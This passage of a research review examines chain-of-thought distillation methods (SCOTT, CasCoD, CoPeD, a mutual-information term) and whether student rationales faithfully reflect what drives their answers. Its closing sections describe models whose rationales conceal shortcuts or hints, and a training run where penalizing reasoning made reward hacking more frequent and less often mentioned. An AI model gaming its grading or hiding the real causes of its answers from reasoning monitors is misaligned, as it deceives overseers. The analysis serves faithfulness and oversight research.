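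Since LAS can't show that the answers depend on the rationales, the researchers also replaced a random half of the tokens in each student's rationale and had the student answer again. The student trained on human rationales lost only 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so it must have been getting most of its answers from the question. Students of the improved teacher lost more, and the SCOTT students, which were also trained on wrong answers, lost the most. The SCOTT students also gained the most when the researchers replaced the students' rationales with ones the teacher had written for the right answer.

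These results are good evidence that SCOTT increased text dependence, but they don't show which part of the rationale the student follows. Many of the teacher's rationales end by restating the answer, as in "Thus, someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries." Replacing half the tokens damages that sentence too, and the teacher's corrected rationale supplies a new one, so a student that only copied its answer from the last sentence could produce the same results. Removing the conclusions from the rationales in both training and testing would show how much of the effect comes from the reasons.

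Larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at answering without the rationale, which is plausible, but the way they calculate LAS could produce part of the drop. A more accurate student gives more of the answers that the observer would predict from the question alone, which leaves less room for rationales to improve the predictions. If the observer can predict 60 percent of a student's answers from the question, rationales can add up to 40 points, but at 80 percent they can add only 20.

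SCOTT did much worse when other groups used it as a baseline. Dai and colleagues found that it scored 42.4 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 54.2 for an ordinary rationale-first student. Xie, Yao and colleagues found gaps of 15 points for LLaMA2-7B and 41 for Mistral-7B in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025). Both groups used ChatGPT as the teacher. Wang and colleagues had chosen GPT-NeoX because they needed its token probabilities, which ChatGPT didn't provide in the same way, so the later comparisons may have tested only SCOTT's training on wrong answers. They still show that this training can reduce accuracy on harder problems.

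### Learning the rationale and the answer in two steps

Dai and colleagues blame low accuracy on what they call a preset answer: the student settles on an answer when it reads the question, and this distorts the rationale. Their method, CasCoD, splits each example in two. In one half the student sees the question and learns to write the rationale, and in the other it sees the question and the rationale and learns to write the answer. The loss is

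(1 − α)[−log P(r | q)] + α[−log P(a | q, r)]

The ordinary rationale-first loss, −log P(r, a | q), is already the sum of the rationale term and the answer term. CasCoD mainly changes their weighting. If a rationale has 99 tokens and the answer has one, the answer contributes one of the 100 per-token terms in the ordinary loss, whereas Dai and colleagues give it a weight of 0.3. CasCoD also leaves the linking phrase "Therefore, the answer is" out of the loss.

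The table shows their results for LLaMA2-7B. All the students trained on BIG-Bench Hard, and the column for unfamiliar tasks gives the average result across four other test sets.

| Student | BIG-Bench Hard | Unfamiliar tasks | LAS, ChatGPT as observer | LAS, GPT-4 as observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.5 | 47.4 | – | – |
| Rationale-first | 54.2 | 38.8 | 40.8 | 29.8 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 27.9 | 36.2 | 29.4 |
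| CasCoD | 59.4 | 47.2 | 40.8 | 31.6 |

CasCoD was clearly more accurate than ordinary rationale-first training, especially on unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, however, it only matched a student that wrote no rationales. It had no advantage in LAS with one observer and a 1.8-point advantage with the other. The weighting may not fully explain the gain in accuracy, because CasCoD beat ordinary training on unfamiliar tasks at every weight the researchers tried, and a version that handled both parts in a single pass did worse.

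To test their explanation, Dai and colleagues compared the answer each student gave immediately (its early answer) with the one it gave after writing a rationale. On ARC-Challenge, when the early answer was right, the final answer was right 69.7 percent of the time for the rationale-first student and 83.9 percent for CasCoD. When the early answer was wrong, the figures were 49.2 and 49.1 percent. Dai and colleagues conclude that CasCoD makes better use of right early answers and resists wrong ones.

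The same numbers also support the opposite reading, because CasCoD's final answers were more closely associated with its early ones than the rationale-first student's were. If the early answer made no difference, a student would be equally accurate in both cases. The gap was 20.5 points for the rationale-first student and 34.8 for CasCoD, and CasCoD's gap was also wider on the other three test sets, by 2 to 11 points. Some of this association must come from the questions, since an easy question is easy with or without a rationale. But the test gives no sign that CasCoD made the student rely less on its early answer. The loss doesn't require that either, because the student is still given the question when it learns to answer.

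### Weighting examples by their rationales

CoPeD, a method from Xie and colleagues, adds a correction task. The student gets a question, a faulty rationale and the words "the rationale is wrong", and must write a correct rationale. This is almost the opposite of SCOTT, which trains a student to follow a faulty rationale to its conclusion. A student that has learned to repair bad reasoning might do worse on an editing test because it would correct the edited rationale instead of following it.

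In the answering task, the student writes a rationale, then "the rationale is right", then the answer. Those words follow every rationale in this part of the training data, so the student will probably learn to write them regardless of what its rationale says. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the student struggles to tell whether its own rationales are correct.

CoPeD also gives more weight to examples whose rationales seem to support the answer. For each example, let Lᵣ be the loss on the rationale and Lₐ the loss on the answer. The weight is proportional to

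exp(−(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ)

where τ controls how much the weights differ. Xie and colleagues describe the sum as a measure of reliability and the difference as a measure of how well the rationale and answer align. But the sum of two numbers plus the gap between them is always twice the larger number, so the weight depends only on whichever loss is larger. An example gets a high weight if both its rationale and its answer are easy to predict. That includes examples where the answer is obvious from the question and the rationale is irrelevant. A more direct measure of support would be how much the rationale raises the answer's probability:

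log P(a | q, r) − log P(a | q)

The next table shows their results for LLaMA2-7B. The last two columns give ChatGPT's and GPT-4's judgments of whether each rationale supported the student's own answer, which Xie and colleagues call faithfulness, and whether it supported the correct answer.

| Student | BIG-Bench Hard | Unfamiliar tasks | Supports own answer | Supports right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
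| Rationale-first | 58.5 | 40.7 | 74.2 | 59.3 |
| CasCoD | 60.2 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 64.9 |
| CoPeD | 69.8 | 48.7 | 81.2 | 70.2 |

The gain on BIG-Bench Hard is large, but 69.8 percent is the best of five results on the same test questions, each with a different value of τ. With Mistral-7B as the student, CoPeD beat CasCoD by 4.7 points on BIG-Bench Hard but trailed it by about 1.6 points on unfamiliar tasks.

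The faithfulness score is closer to a measure of plausibility. A student that guesses from a shortcut and then writes a convincing argument for its guess gets the highest score. Xie and colleagues didn't edit the rationales, so their results don't show whether CoPeD's answers depend on its rationales more than other students' answers depend on theirs.

### Tying the two tasks together

In a two-task student, any connection between answers and rationales has to be internal. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Chain-of-Thought Distillation* tries to strengthen it. Let v be the student's representation of a question when it answers, and z its representation of the same question when it explains. Their mutual information is the average, over questions, of

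log [P(z, v) / (P(z) P(v))]

It is zero if one representation provides no information about the other, and it rises as each becomes easier to predict from the other.

A student with separate halves for answering and explaining could also have high mutual information, because both halves process the same question. Mutual information is also hard to compute, so the researchers maximize an upper bound on it instead. This weakens the derivation, because the bound can rise without the mutual information rising. The term they finally add to the loss of Hsieh and colleagues trains the student to give high probability to the same words in both tasks.

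The extra term does seem to help accuracy a little.

| Student | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, two-task | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |
| T5-Base, with the extra term | 89.50 | 51.20 | 63.88 | 68.00 |
| T5-Small, two-task | 83.43 | 42.90 | 43.24 | 48.00 |
| T5-Small, with the extra term | 83.23 | 43.70 | 43.90 | 52.50 |

For T5-Base, the gains come to about 16 questions on ANLI, 7 on CommonsenseQA and 5 on SVAMP.

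The researchers had GPT-4 rate 50 rationales per dataset from 1 to 5 and checked whether better rationales went with right answers, but they didn't test faithfulness. On SVAMP, the correlation rose from 0.12 for the ordinary two-task student to 0.42 with the extra term. With only 50 examples, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and on CommonsenseQA the correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Even a reliable correlation would be hard to interpret, because a student that produced its answers and rationales separately would still tend to fail at both on hard questions. In a single round of ratings, the rationales scored slightly lower with the extra term on three of the four datasets.

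One example in the paper suggests a link between the tasks even without the extra term. In the problem, Julia played with 16 children on Monday, 12 more than on Tuesday. The ordinary two-task student's explanation gave "16 + 16 + 12 = 22" children for Tuesday, and its answer was also 22. The sum is 44, and two separate computations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number by chance. This is only one example, but researchers could count matching errors across a whole test set. These would be much better evidence of a connection than matching right answers.

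### Whether obedience makes a rationale honest

SCOTT trains the student to take its answer from the rationale. It doesn't control why the student writes that rationale in the first place. Suppose a student has learned the planted shortcut that offensive posts mention a username. It sees @AnonymousCookie, writes "This post insults the reader", and takes the answer "offensive" from that sentence. If an experimenter changes the sentence to "This post is friendly", the student answers "not offensive". Its text dependence is as high as it could be, but the username determined the answer and the rationale doesn't mention it. The path is

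username → rationale → answer

and SCOTT strengthens only the arrow from the rationale to the answer. *Causal Consistency Regularization* (2025), which trains models so that their output depends strongly on their reasoning trace, is open to the same objection.

Models do behave this way, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment, where a professor's hint shaped a distilled student's reasoning without appearing in it.

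One advantage of training a student to follow its rationale, as SCOTT does, is that the rationale becomes at least one of the causes of its answer. Someone who finds a mistake in the rationale has probably found one that mattered, and can correct the answer by correcting the text, as Wang and colleagues did with the teacher's rationales. This training also makes shortcuts easier to notice. If the student calls a harmless post "offensive" because of the username, it has to write a rationale that leads to that answer, such as that the post insults the reader, and anyone who reads the post can see that it doesn't. A two-task student could rely on the username and still write a true and harmless description of the post.

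This is a good reason to want obedience, but it doesn't make the rationale honest. Checking the rationale exposes a shortcut only when the shortcut leads the student to write something a reader can recognize as false. If the post is offensive, the student can write a true rationale that leads to the right answer, and the reader won't know that the username prompted it. The student will then fail on a friendly post that mentions someone, a failure the reader could have predicted from an honest rationale.

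Researchers could measure how much of a shortcut survives SCOTT by training a student on data where usernames predict which posts are labeled as insulting. A student that learned to judge posts by their content would no longer base its answers on the username. If the shortcut had only moved into the rationale, the answers would still follow the username, and the rationales would claim that friendly posts contained insults.

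Training can also target the link between a model's rationale and what actually influenced its answer. Hase and Potts do this by rewarding reasoning that helps an observer predict the model's other answers. An observer who reads "This post insults the reader" would expect the answer to stay the same if the username were removed. If the answer changes, the reasoning earns no reward, however closely the student followed it. The models Hase and Potts trained got better at reporting hints that pushed them toward an answer, but not hints that pushed them away from one. They may have learned to report one kind of influence without getting better at reporting influences in general.

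The reward needs to compare the reasoning with the model's behavior, because a penalty on the wording alone can make reasoning less informative. This happened in a small Google training run that wasn't part of any production model. The run accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

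SCOTT is less exposed to this problem because its added loss scores the answer, not the wording of the rationale. The risk would be greater if a developer rewarded students whenever a judge found that their rationales supported their answers, which is the measure Xie and colleagues call faithfulness. A student could earn that reward just by writing more convincing rationales.
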